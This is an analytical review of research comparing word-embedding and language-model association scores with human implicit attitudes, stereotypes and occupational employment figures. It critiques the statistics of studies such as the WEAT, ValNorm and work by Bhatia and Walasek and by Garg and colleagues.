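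A null hypothesis usually states that there is no effect, but this one is a substantial causal claim. Calling it "null" makes it the default before anyone has produced direct evidence for it. The embedding results do show that text contains the necessary information and that a fairly simple program can extract it. But they would look the same if people's attitudes shaped what they write. Experience could also shape both attitudes and writing, since people stung by wasps come to dislike them and write about being stung. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the language that learners encounter and then measure the learners' associations.

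There are also reasons to doubt that people learn from text as GloVe does. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would need more than 75,000 years to hear the 840 billion in GloVe's training text. People can also understand what a sentence claims, while GloVe uses only counts of which words occur near each other. Harald Korneliussen, a reader of the blog post, noted that a text discussing the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it in the vectors. That could happen even if the text argued against the stereotype, although the argument might persuade a human reader.

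Caliskan and colleagues suggest that psychologists could use the method to look for a suspected implicit association in text before recruiting participants, or to study groups who can no longer take a test, such as people of past centuries. They add that their results make the IAT more credible. But they also use the IAT as the standard for judging the embedding test, and agreement between the two does not show what either one measures.

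### The pleasantness of ordinary words

Flowers and weapons are easy cases, since most people would call flowers pleasant and weapons unpleasant. Toney-Wails and Caliskan set a harder task, ValNorm, which uses a list of words that people have rated for valence, meaning how positive or negative a word feels. The single-category test then scores each word, using the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the flowers and insects test as attributes. The ValNorm result is the correlation between these scores and the human ratings.

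American college students rated the main list of 399 words in the 1980s. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.88 with scores from seven sets of English word vectors, which were made with four different methods. One of the seven, ConceptNet Numberbatch, reached 0.86 even though its developers had reduced its social biases, so the result does not seem to depend on stereotypes about groups.

This is better evidence of a match in strength than the ten original tests are, because the scores have to follow differences of degree across hundreds of words. However, the ratings are an explicit measure, in which people say how pleasant a word is, so a high correlation with them does not show that the vectors match the response times in an IAT.

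The figure of 0.88 may be somewhat inflated. The 50 attribute words came from the same 1980s ratings as the words being scored, so up to an eighth of the scored words also helped to define the scale. *Love*, for example, is a pleasant attribute and has a cosine of 1 with itself, which can raise its average similarity to the pleasant words by up to 0.04. Toney-Wails and Caliskan do not describe removing such words. They found lower correlations with two longer lists, of 1,034 and 13,915 words, and suggest that the shorter list did best because it was designed to measure pleasantness. It may also have done best because overlapping words make up a smaller share of the longer lists.

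Models can also learn valence from far less text than the 840 billion tokens used to train GloVe. Toney-Wails and Caliskan trained vectors on samples from 89 million lines of film and television subtitles, and using a tenth of the lines lowered the correlation by about 0.04. If a line averages seven words, that tenth contains about 62 million words, and someone who hears 30,000 words a day would hear that many in under six years. People could therefore hear enough language to learn the pleasantness of common words in this way, although the experiment did not test stereotypes.

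The correlation stayed between 0.75 and 0.82 with vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1990. The ratings still came from students in the 1980s, so most of the words they found pleasant already had pleasant associations in much older books. The earliest decade had vectors for only 280 of the 399 words, so that result leaves out many words that were rare at the time.

### Other languages

Toney-Wails and Caliskan also compared vectors in seven languages with ratings by speakers of each. The correlation was 0.87 for English, 0.85 for Chinese and Portuguese, 0.83 for Spanish, 0.80 for German, 0.79 for Polish and 0.73 for Turkish. Speakers' ratings agree closely across these languages, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.96 on 143 shared words. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) similarly found that English, Polish and French vectors largely share the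 direction from negative to positive, with English and Polish especially close.

The association tests varied more across the seven languages: the variance of the effect sizes was 0.13 for flowers and insects, 0.09 for instruments and weapons, and 0.45 for gender and science. Toney-Wails and Caliskan conclude that gender stereotypes depend on culture while basic valence is widely shared. But part of the variation in the gender test comes from grammar. In Polish the stereotype appeared reversed, and most of the Polish science words were grammatically feminine nouns. When the researchers removed the direction of grammatical gender from the vectors, the result moved towards the stereotype.

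Translation also introduces errors. In the Chinese word lists, the weapon *club* became a social club, *tank* became a can or jar, and the insect *fly* became the verb "to fly". These errors are more likely to weaken an effect than to create one.

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, had already translated the tests into six languages. They found that the results depended on the type of embedding and, to their surprise, seemed weaker in vectors trained on social media. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, used most of these translations but doubted that they were a fair test. In the Spanish list, for instance, *fiddle* and *violin* both became *violín*, and *blade* became *hoja*, which can also mean a sheet of paper. So they asked native speakers to write new lists of 25 flowers, insects, instruments,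 weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things familiar in their own culture.

They used 82 of these lists in nine languages. The table gives the effect sizes in static vectors trained on Wikipedia. The first figure in each pair is for the translated list (the original list for English), and the second is the median for the native speakers' lists.

| Language | Native lists | Flowers / insects | Instruments / weapons |
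| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5 | 1.7 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Arabic | 1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Catalan | 2 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| German | 24 | 1.3 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Spanish | 10 | 1.5 / 1.2 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Croatian | 12 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 0.7 |
| Italian | 24 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 0.9 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
| Turkish | 2 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.4 |

Every figure is clearly positive except the one for Arabic flowers and insects. The table does not reliably rank how much each culture prefers flowers, partly because the results depend on the training text. With vectors trained on web text as well as Wikipedia, the translated list gave 0.8 for Arabic and 1.6 for Turkish, which put Turkish above English at 1.3. The Arabic Wikipedia vectors also lacked 14 of the terms in the translated flowers and insects test.

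Even within one language, the results depend on the choice of words. In one set of English vectors, trained on about 1.8 billion words of web text, the flower and insect results from three of the five native speakers' lists were compatible with no effect. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño also checked whether the effects arose because pleasant words are more common in text than unpleasant ones. With the translated lists alone, differences in this imbalance accounted for about half of the variation in the flower and insect effect. When they included all the native speakers' lists, the relationship disappeared.

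The effects were much weaker in vectors taken from language models such as BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Most were close to zero, and some were reversed, with insects closer than flowers to the pleasant words. These models normally compute a word's vector from the sentence around it, but the researchers gave them single words so that the languages could be compared fairly.

The study has no IAT results from speakers of the nine languages. It assumes that people everywhere prefer flowers to insects and instruments to weapons, and attributes departures from this to the vectors. Without measurements of Arabic and Croatian speakers, a low score in either language could mean that the vectors are poor, the words were badly chosen or the preference is weaker among its speakers.

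## Do test scores track how strongly people hold an association?

Lynott, Kansal and colleagues compared the strength of associations in text and in people in *Modelling the IAT* (2012), five years before Caliskan and colleagues published the WEAT. They gathered 16 IATs with 1,825 participants, on topics such as race, obesity, alcohol and doping in sport. The effects in people ranged from −0.49 (participants were slightly faster on the pairing that was supposed to be harder) to 3.65, a much wider spread than in the eight IATs of the WEAT paper.

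### Counting word pairs

Lynott and colleagues did not use vectors. They went to a collection of short word sequences that Google had taken from more than a trillion words of web pages, and counted how often a category word such as *flower* occurred within a few places of an attribute word such as *nice*, in either order and with at most three words between them. Writing n for these counts, summed over all the attribute words, the score for flowers and insects is

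ratio = [ n(flower, pleasant) + n(insect, unpleasant) ] / [ n(flower, unpleasant) + n(insect, pleasant) ]

A ratio above 1 means the words co-occur more often in the pairing people find easy. Across the 16 topics, the ratios correlated at 0.78 with the effects in people, so a straight-line prediction from the counts accounts for 61% of the variation in the human effects (R² = 0.61). Taking logarithms of the counts first gave almost the same R², 0.60.

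With only sixteen points, the estimate of the correlation is imprecise. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.92, which corresponds to an R² between 0.22 and 0.85. But they are not fully independent, since three of the IATs concern obesity, three concern gender, and three other topics each appear twice. The obesity tests supplied 1,032 of the participants.

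Raw counts also mix association with word frequency. Suppose *flower* is five times as common as *insect*, pleasant words are twice as common as unpleasant ones, and all are scattered through the text at random. The relative counts would then be 10 for flower and pleasant, 1 for insect and unpleasant, 5 for flower and unpleasant, and 2 for insect and pleasant. The ratio would be (10 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 1.57, even though the words have no association. If people also tend to prefer things they often read about, frequency alone could produce part of the correlation.

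Lynott, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Implicit Attitudes with Large Corpora*, extended the work to dozens of IATs with more than 10,000 participants. Raw counts again correlated significantly with the human effects, as did conditional probabilities (how likely one word is, given that the other has occurred). Measures based on log-likelihood did much worse. These measures usually compare a count with the count expected from the words' frequencies, so their poor results fit the suspicion that frequency helped the raw counts. But they also grow with the amount of evidence, which may be why they did worse.

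More recent work confirms that simple co-occurrence counts are enough to get the direction of an association right. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, repeated the ten tests of the 2017 paper on about 67 million words of web text, using positive PMI instead of cosine. Nine of the ten associations were significant; the exception was the one for mental and physical illness. Only five were significant with a measure of shared neighbours, which is closer to what cosine captures.

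Across the eight tests that have an IAT counterpart, the effect sizes from direct counts were almost uncorrelated with the effects in people (about −0.04). Eight tests are too few to settle much, and these effect sizes, like the original WEAT's, discard the size of the difference.

Apsel and Jones also examined the associations that make up each score. Men's names occurred about equally with career and family words, so the whole career effect came from women's names, which were less associated with career and more with family. In the race tests, both White and Black names tended to occur more with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, but the gap was wider for White names. Like these scores, an IAT result is a difference between two differences, so a person's result could match a text's exactly even if the underlying associations differed.

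### Ninety-five topics

*Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) is the largest comparison across topics. It uses 95 IATs from Project Implicit, with about 200,000 completed responses. The topics include dogs and cats, astrology and science, television and books, the Red Sox and the Yankees, and Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. All 95 tests are evaluative, meaning that people sort the two concepts together with good and bad words.

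Bhatia and Walasek averaged the D scores for each topic and tried to predict the 95 averages. Topics had around 2,100 responses each on average, so most of the random noise in individual scores cancels out. The IAT's modest reliability for individuals is therefore a weak explanation for any failure to predict these averages.

For the text side, they used word2vec vectors trained on news articles, which cover more than 3 million words and phrases, including *Burger King* and *free will*. They calculated WEAT scores with the good and bad words of the 1998 IAT but did not divide by the standard deviation, because they found that dividing obscured differences between topics. Even without the division, R² was only 0.13 (a correlation of 0.36).

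The WEAT's performance depended on which good and bad words it used. It performed poorly with the ten most positive and ten most negative words from a list of 13,915 that people had rated for valence. R² rose to 0.20 when Bhatia and Walasek split the whole list into positive and negative halves of 6,957 words each.

Their best method dropped the WEAT and used the ratings themselves. It fits a formula that predicts a word's valence from the 300 numbers in its vector:

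valence of w = β₀ + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₃₀₀w₃₀₀

Ridge regression finds the β values that best reproduce the ratings of the 13,915 words, with a penalty on large values to keep the model from fitting quirks of particular words. On rated words left out of the fitting, R² was 0.62. The prediction for dogs and cats is the estimated valence of *dogs* minus that of *cats*. Like the WEAT, the model scores a word by its position along a single line, but its line is fitted to thousands of ratings.

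This valence model, trained without any IAT data, reached an R² of 0.26, twice that of the original WEAT. The correlation is 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.65, so R² could plausibly be between about 0.12 and 0.42. Similar models trained on ratings of arousal, anger, fear and other emotions did worse. The vectors and the IAT results therefore mostly have pleasantness in common, rather than emotional charge in general.

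Bhatia and Walasek also looked at the four tests in the 2017 paper that compare concepts on pleasantness and have an IAT counterpart. The WEAT matched the direction of the human effect on all four, but its correlation with the size of the human effects was 0.26. The effect sizes printed in the 2017 paper give the same figure. The valence model's correlation was 0.58. Neither correlation means much, and the 95 topics are far better evidence, because with only four points the 95% interval around 0.58 runs from about −0.86 to 0.99.

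With an R² of 0.26, the valence model has a typical error only 14% smaller than that of guessing the overall average for every topic.

### Words and pictures

Much of the model's poor fit came from IATs that used images, for which R² was 0.12, compared with 0.55 for IATs that used words. The figure for words is close to the 0.61 that Lynott and colleagues found using only word IATs.

When a test uses pictures, the researcher has no word list to look up, so Bhatia and Walasek used the names of the categories, such as *pepsi*, *coke*, *old_people* and *young_people*. The model predicted a preference for Pepsi over Coke and for old people over young people, but people's average scores showed the opposite preferences. *Coke* is also a name for cocaine and for a fuel made from coal, which probably lowered its estimated valence.

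Bhatia and Walasek attribute the second error to relying on single, rare phrases, but news text may also reflect the association only weakly. In the 2017 paper, vectors trained on news also showed no preference for young people, and that test used first names instead of phrases.

Adding words that participants had come up with for the picture topics raised R² over all topics from 0.26 to 0.32. The researchers added these words after seeing the first results, so the gain needs confirmation on new data. Still, it suggests that the low figure for pictures is partly due to the search terms rather than an absence of associations in text.

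The high figure for words has the opposite problem. One of the IATs compares *skeptical* with *trusting*, trait words that are already mildly negative and mildly positive in ordinary use. A model trained to predict the pleasantness of words should do well on such topics. Predicting attitudes toward a brand or a film star is harder, because the attitude is toward the brand or person and the word is only a label.

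### Implicit and explicit measures

Project Implicit also asked its participants about each topic directly, with 11 explicit measures such as liking, warmth and overall preference. The valence model predicted all 11 less well than it predicted the IAT, which counts against the idea that text simply records what people say they like. The highest R² was 0.13, for participants' beliefs about their culture's attitudes. The only other statistically significant results were for gut reactions and negative thoughts.

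The table shows how well different predictors account for the average IAT results. The last two rows are adjusted for the number of predictors.

| Predictors of the average D score | R² |
| --- | --- |
| WEAT with the words of the 1998 IAT | 0.13 |
| Self-reported preference | 0.24 |
| Valence model | 0.26 |
| Self-reported preference and valence model | 0.41 |
| All 11 explicit measures | 0.26 |
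| All 11 explicit measures and valence model | 0.37 |

Text adds information beyond what people report. People's stated preference between two things accounts for 24% of the variation, and the valence model adds another 17 percentage points. The model still adds 11 percentage points after all 11 explicit measures are included.

Bhatia and Walasek go further and conclude that language "uniquely" tracks implicit attitudes. Part of their evidence is that the valence model predicts the IAT better than any single explicit measure does, but its 0.26 is nearly equal to the best explicit measure's 0.24. They also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures by how strongly they correlate. Nine personal explicit measures formed one group, two measures of perceived cultural attitudes formed another, and the IAT and the valence model formed the third.

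They call this result unequivocal, but the IAT correlates nearly as strongly with self-reported preference (0.49) as with the valence model (0.51). Nine questions about how much people like something will correlate strongly with each other and form their own group, so the IAT is grouped with whatever remains. Almost three quarters of the variation in the IAT averages is not shared with the valence model.

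*Echoes of Culture* supports the basic pattern with a different set of 55 topics. Vectors from contemporary English correlated strongly and robustly with Americans' implicit attitudes but not with their explicit ones. Correlations with these implicit attitudes were also strong for vectors made from English books across 200 years and for vectors from most of the 53 other languages tested.

That persistence complicates the idea that a model absorbs the attitudes of a particular society. Every comparison used the attitudes of present-day English-speaking Americans. If old books or text in another language can predict those attitudes, much of the agreement must come from evaluations that change little between times and places, such as a preference for love over money. Because the study compared the texts with Americans' attitudes, it does not show that speakers of the 53 languages hold the attitudes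 found in their own texts.

Bhatia and Walasek suggest that text matches implicit measures better than explicit ones because text and implicit measures both carry cultural associations that people may not endorse or even notice. In line with this, their model predicted IAT results better for topics on which participants felt cultural pressure to think a certain way.

Allidina, Long and colleagues (2023) offer a more specific reason in *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations*. Their participants took the usual IAT on race and a second IAT that measured how they represented oppression. Those with stronger representations of oppression showed more prejudice on the implicit measure but less on the explicit one. Someone who thinks of Black Americans as victims of injustice may therefore be quick to pair them with bad words. Reporting on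 inequality can affect word vectors in the same way, so it is risky to read agreement between text and the IAT as a match in prejudice. The two could agree without both reflecting dislike.

### Does pleasantness drive stereotypes too?

The tests on the 95 topics all measure associations with good and bad. Other IATs, such as the career test, measure stereotypes, which link a group with a trait or a role. In *The relationship between implicit intergroup attitudes and beliefs*, Kurdi, Mann and colleagues (2019) found a tight connection between implicit attitudes towards a group and implicit beliefs about it, in correlational, experimental and archival studies alike. Attitudes and beliefs can differ more on explicit measures, where a person may call a group competent without liking it.

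In an earlier conference presentation, *Implicit Stereotypes Reflect Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Ryan and Banaji (2017) reported giving White Americans an IAT with the traits *athletic* and *wimpy*. Although a familiar American stereotype links Black people with athletic ability, the participants associated White people with *athletic* and Black people with *wimpy*, giving their own group the more flattering word. In replications with three other social categories, evaluation also tended to override the content of the stereotype.

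Writing about sport would probably bring words for Black people close to *athletic* in word vectors trained on text. The vectors would then reflect the stereotype but predict the opposite of these participants' IAT result. A model that estimated only the valence of each word might predict the result correctly without any information about athletes.

The same mechanism could also make an embedding test match human results for the wrong reason. The family words in the career test, such as *wedding*, are probably more pleasant on average than career words such as *salary*. If female names are more pleasant than male ones, both in text and in people's minds, pleasantness would explain some of the career effect in both embeddings and people. Researchers could check this by removing the part of each score that pleasantness predicts and measuring how well the embedding and human scores still agree.

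### Comparing countries

Another way to test whether scores track strength is to keep the topic fixed and vary the people. In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared gender–career IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries with word vectors trained on the languages spoken there. Speakers tended to have a stronger association when their language's vectors linked men with careers and women with family more strongly.

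This comes closer than *Echoes of Culture* to testing whether text reflects the people who write it, because it compares each population with its own language. It also avoids a problem with comparing across topics, since topics such as *love* and *money* differ in many ways unrelated to attitudes.

The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. More than 650,000 tests give precise averages for most countries, but the reliability of the correlation depends on the number of independent cases, and countries are not independent of one another. With 39 countries and 25 languages, some countries must share a language and so get the same score for their text. Countries with different languages may still share a religion, a colonial past or a level of wealth, any of which could affect both what people write and how they respond on an IAT.

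Related countries tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent data points. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. With 39 independent countries, a hypothetical correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.70. If the countries instead fell into ten nearly uniform clusters, the interval would widen to about −0.19 to 0.86, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Comparing regions within the United States removes language differences, but neighbouring regions also resemble each other.

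### Predicting response times word by word

An IAT result for a topic or a country is an average over all the words in the test. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how fast people respond to particular pairs of words within one test, the gender–career IAT. They used data from 802,070 people in the United Kingdom and the United States between 2005 and 2021.

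The baseline regression predicted mean response times from the country and from each word's frequency, letters and syllables. The researchers then added the distance between words in one language model and checked whether the predictions improved. They expected faster responses for words that lie closer together. If *Ben* is nearer to *career* than to *family*, people should sort *Ben* faster when male names share a key with career words.

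They repeated this with 25 language models in 675 variants. The models ranged from simple ones that counted neighbouring words to large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The large language models were Meta's Llama models and models from the company Mistral, released in 2023 and 2024. Variants of the smaller models differed in training text, the number of neighbouring words they took into account and vector length.

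The highest correlation, 0.66 in absolute value, came from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and nine of the top ten models were large language models. Ranking the models by how much they improved on the baseline instead put word2vec models in nine of the top ten places. The best was trained on about 200 million words of British television subtitles, a tiny fraction of what Llama models train on.

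Most variants added little, and only about a third significantly improved on the baseline, based on figures for the four families of models that range from 30% to 47%. The paper also gives an overall figure of 48%, but that is higher than the share in any family. As a check, Porshnev and colleagues randomly split the participants into two halves, and 199 of the 675 variants met all three of their criteria for consistency.

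The results for the two halves correlated at more than 0.99, which shows that averages from 400,000 people are stable. But both halves saw the same words, so the correlation does not show that the best variant would predict response times for other names and career words. With 675 variants to choose from, some are likely to fit a particular short list by luck.

### Why an absolute correlation can mislead

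Porshnev and colleagues reported absolute values because the sign of the correlation differed between models. For most models it was positive, as they had expected, so people responded more slowly when the words were further apart. For the large language models and GloVe it was consistently negative, meaning people responded faster when the words were further apart.

One possible explanation was the extra training that many large language models receive to make their answers less biased. Porshnev and colleagues rejected this as the main cause because GloVe has had no such training. They suspect a difference between names and common nouns. The test mixes first names such as *Rebecca* with nouns such as *business*, and people responded faster to the names. The large language models separated the two types sharply, with a correlation of 0.82 between distance and word type in one variant of Llama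 2. The way these models split words may contribute to this. Mistral, for example, breaks *Michelle* into three pieces.

Four invented cases show how word type can determine the test result. In these cases, the model places names further from the category words than it places nouns.

| Word and category | Distance | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Ben*, career | 0.80 | 700 ms |
| *Ben*, family | 0.84 | 720 ms |
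| *salary*, male | 0.50 | 800 ms |
| *salary*, female | 0.54 | 820 ms |

For each word, the stereotypical pairing is both closer and faster, as the theory predicts. Yet the correlation between distance and response time over all four rows is −0.95, because people respond faster to names than to nouns, while the model places names farther away. If names were instead nearer than nouns and the model had the stereotype backwards, with distances of 0.24 and 0.20 for *Ben* and 0.54 and 0.50 for *salary*, the correlation would be +0.95. The sign of the correlation therefore doesn't show whether the model has the right gender associations, and neither does its absolute value, which is the same in both cases.

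Porshnev and colleagues' explanation also has a gap. They report that names have smaller distances than common nouns in the large language models. People also respond faster to names, so this should produce a positive correlation, but the one they set out to explain is negative. At one point they call the measures similarities instead of distances, and confusing the two would explain the discrepancy. As it stands, word type can explain the strength of the correlations but not their negative sign.

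A cleaner test would compare each word's response times in the two versions of the task. *Ben* has the same frequency, length and word type in both, so the difference between its two times should mostly reflect the pairing. The test would then check whether that difference is larger for words whose distances to the two categories differ more.

Stereotypes are not the only thing that affects the distance between two words. In the GloVe vectors that Porshnev and colleagues used, *business* is slightly closer to *family* than to *career*, presumably because of the phrase *family business*. A follow-up paper, *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge* (Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4.7 million individual trials from 42,849 people. The language models again captured patterns in the responses, and older models such as word2vec generally did better than the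 large language models.

Porshnev and colleagues describe their correlations as considerably stronger than those of Bhatia and Walasek, but the two studies predict different things. Bhatia and Walasek's correlation of 0.51 across 95 topics means that text helps predict which attitudes are strong. The correlation of 0.66 that Porshnev and colleagues found within the career test means that a model helps predict which words people sort quickly, and people may sort a word quickly for reasons unrelated to gender.

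### How much of the variation does text account for?

The WEAT accounts for about 13% of the variation in average attitudes on a wide range of topics, and the best text-based model accounts for about 26%. With better search terms for the picture tests, the model accounts for 32%. It accounts for 55% on tests that use only words, which is close to the 61% from the 16 earlier IATs.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an R² of 0.26 means the model would correctly pick the stronger of two attitudes about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rises to about 77% for word-based tests and falls to about 62% for the WEAT. So the strengths of associations in text and in people are related, but WEAT scores are only a rough guide to how strongly people hold an association.

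The higher figures also depend on thousands of human ratings, which the valence model needs to find the direction in the vectors that corresponds to pleasantness. Nearly all the information it then uses to score dogs or Denzel Washington comes from the news articles, but the articles alone would not have been enough to identify that direction.

All these percentages describe differences between topics, after averaging over thousands of people. A single set of vectors explains none of the differences between individuals.

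## Do occupation scores follow employment figures or popular stereotypes?

Government statistics give the share of nurses or plumbers who are women, so the gender scores of occupation words can be checked against real figures, unlike attitude scores, which have no true value to compare them with. Caliskan and colleagues made this comparison for 50 occupations with their factual association test (WEFAT). The words' gender scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job in the United States in 2015.

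Official job titles often have several words, but the vectors represent single words, so the researchers shortened titles to a broader term (*chemical engineer* became *engineer*) and dropped occupations where this was impossible. The final list includes *plumber*, *electrician*, *hairdresser* and *hygienist*. Occupation scores from GloVe and word2vec correlated at 0.88, so the choice of embedding made little difference.

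A second test used first names that both men and women have, such as *Kelly*, *Leslie* and *Jordan*. The researchers took the most popular names from each 10% band of gender frequency in the 1990 census. Because some names are also ordinary words (*Will*, for example), they removed the 20% of names whose vectors were least typical of names. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that this correlation was lower than the one for occupations because the census data were old.

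Vectors can pick up a fact without any stereotype, as they do with names. Writers call a particular Leslie *he* or *she* according to that person's gender, and those pronouns affect the vector for *Leslie*. The same could happen with nurses and plumbers, and Caliskan and colleagues describe the occupation result as "veridical", or true to the facts. But stereotypes about jobs also tend to follow employment, because people think of nurses as women partly because most nurses are women. We would therefore expect a high correlation with employment whether the scores reflect the facts or the stereotypes.

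### Why a second study found a weaker link

Garg and colleagues compared occupation words in word2vec vectors trained on Google News with the same year's employment figures and found an r² of 0.499. The gap between the two studies looks larger than it is because they report different statistics. An r² of 0.499 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.90 in the first study. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval is about 0.83 to 0.94 for the first study's correlation and about 0.56 to 0.81 for the second's, assuming the second study used the same 66 occupations as its preprint.

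The training text does not explain the gap. In their 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues also tried GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, the web text used for the 0.90 result. The r² was only 0.127, compared with 0.085 for vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. If the text were responsible, using web text should have brought the two studies' results closer together.

The lists of occupations differ more. Garg and colleagues also scored occupations decade by decade from 1910, so they needed words that matched historical census categories. Their list includes *blacksmith*, *mason*, *porter* and *weaver*, some of which are also surnames. They excluded the most ambiguous words, such as *smith* and *conductor* (of trains or orchestras), but others remained. For professional occupations alone, such as *nurse*, *engineer* and *judge*, r² rose to 0.595.

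The measures differ too. Unlike WEFAT, the relative norm difference that Garg and colleagues used does not divide by a standard deviation. Suppose *nurse* has average cosines of 0.40 with female words and 0.20 with male words, while *hygienist*, a rarer word, has 0.10 and 0.05. The raw difference is four times as large for *nurse*. If the cosines for *nurse* are also four times as spread out, WEFAT gives both words the same score. That would be right if both jobs had the same share of women. Scoring both lists with both measures would show how much the list and the measure each contribute.

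The link was weaker still for ethnicity, which Garg and colleagues represented with lists of 20 common last names. The r² with employment in 2010 was 0.279 for Hispanic workers compared with White workers, and 0.065 for Asian workers. The three occupations closest to the Asian names were *professor*, *official* and *secretary*. *Professor* fits a familiar stereotype of Asian Americans, but *official* and *secretary* probably come from news about government officials and party secretaries in China.

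### Ratings of stereotypes

To distinguish stereotypes from actual employment, Garg and colleagues used ratings from an earlier study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged how strongly each occupation was stereotypically associated with men or women. About 44 occupations had both ratings and employment figures. The ratings predicted the embedding scores better than the employment figures did.

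The published paper expresses employment as the percentage of women minus the percentage of men. The preprint uses the logarithm of the ratio of women to men.

| Comparison | Published paper | Preprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotype ratings and embedding scores (r²) | 0.655 | 0.66 |
| Employment and embedding scores (r²) | 0.452 | 0.41 |
| What is left of both after accounting for employment (correlation) | 0.811 | 0.65 |

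The last row uses residuals. One regression predicts each occupation's embedding score from its employment figure, and the residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. A second regression does the same for the ratings. If the embedding scores and ratings reflected only employment and unrelated errors, the two sets of residuals would be uncorrelated.

*Nurse* had the largest residual towards women in the preprint. Suppose 90% of nurses are women and 10% are men, a difference of 0.80. Suppose also that the regression line for embedding scores is −0.01 + 0.10 × difference, with positive scores meaning closer to the words for women. The predicted score is 0.07. If the actual score is 0.12, the residual is 0.05, so *nurse* is closer to the female words than employment alone would predict. If the regression line for the raters' scores predicts 0.60 and they give *nurse* 0.90, their residual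 is 0.30, also towards women. A high correlation between the two sets of residuals means that, across many jobs, the vectors and the raters tend to differ from the employment-based predictions in the same direction and by related amounts.

A word can have a residual towards women and still be closer to men than to women. *Sailor* also had one of the ten largest residuals in that direction, though few people think of sailors as women. When a job has very few women, the line predicts a score strongly towards men, so a score only moderately towards men leaves a residual towards women.

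The published correlation of 0.811 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If a is the correlation between scores and ratings, b between scores and employment, and c between ratings and employment, then

correlation of residuals = (a − b × c) / √[ (1 − b²) × (1 − c²) ]

From the published r² values, a is about 0.81 and b is about 0.67. To get 0.811, c would have to be about 0.38 or 0.96. The preprint's figures imply a more plausible c of roughly 0.8, which gives about 0.61 when put into the formula with the published values. So 0.811 is probably too high if all the figures come from the same occupations. A correlation of 0.61 would still be strong evidence that the vectors and the raters share something that employment figures don't explain.

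The preprint also reports a regression that predicts the embedding scores from both ratings and employment. The ratings remained significant (p < 10⁻⁵) but employment did not (p > 0.2), so the employment figures added little to the prediction once the ratings were included.

### What else could the residuals share?

Garg and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture human stereotypes beyond what employment can explain. Some other factor could still explain the correlation between residuals, but it would have to affect both the vectors and the raters, because an error in only one would usually weaken the correlation.

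Word ambiguity is mostly an error of the second kind. *Secretary* had the largest residual towards men in the preprint, although most secretaries are women. News articles often use the word for cabinet members and press secretaries, many of them men. Raters who pictured an office worker would not have made the same error, so ambiguous words probably made the vectors and the raters look less alike than they are.

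Poorly matched employment figures could have the opposite effect. Garg and colleagues combined chemical and electrical engineers under *engineer*, and counted chemists as both chemists and scientists. If a census category has a different share of women from the job people usually mean by the word, the vector scores and the raters' scores will differ from the official figure in the same direction. This would produce correlated residuals even if everyone's beliefs about the job were accurate.

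Outdated facts could have the same effect. The Google News articles cover several years, so the 2015 employment figures do not match them exactly, and people's impressions of a job may date from their childhood. If women have recently entered a profession, both the text and the ratings may still reflect its earlier gender balance.

Newspapers also cover famous surgeons and chief executives far more than typical ones. If the famous ones are mostly men, the vectors will make these jobs look more male than they are. Raters who know surgeons mainly from the news would form the same impression, so the vectors would match a popular belief because both came from the same reporting. Garg and colleagues also caution that the Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the US population.

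### When do vectors match surveys?

Gender and occupations may also be an unusually favourable case. For *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed 247 people about 57 kinds of person, including *judge*, *nurse*, *thug* and *toddler*. The questions covered 17 dimensions, such as age, gender, race, power and links with politics or medicine. They used several measures of association to compare these answers, and three existing sets of ratings, with 12 sets of public word vectors.

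The average correlation between vectors and surveys was 0.32. The choice of vectors could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, while the choice of formula made little difference. The dimension of belief mattered most, with the vectors reflecting beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race. Joseph and Morgan found the same contrast in Garg and colleagues' study, but they quote its r² values of 0.65 and 0.15 as correlations. The actual correlations are about 0.81 and 0.38.

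The vectors were more accurate on dimensions where people's average answers varied more, and this variance accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between dimensions (a correlation of 0.91). A list of jobs that runs from *carpenter* to *nurse* has a wide spread on gender, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Joseph and Morgan note that choosing identities with strong racial associations and weak gender ones might reverse the result. So the 0.90 for occupations is weak evidence of how well vectors would reflect beliefs about, for example, the age or politics of the same workers.

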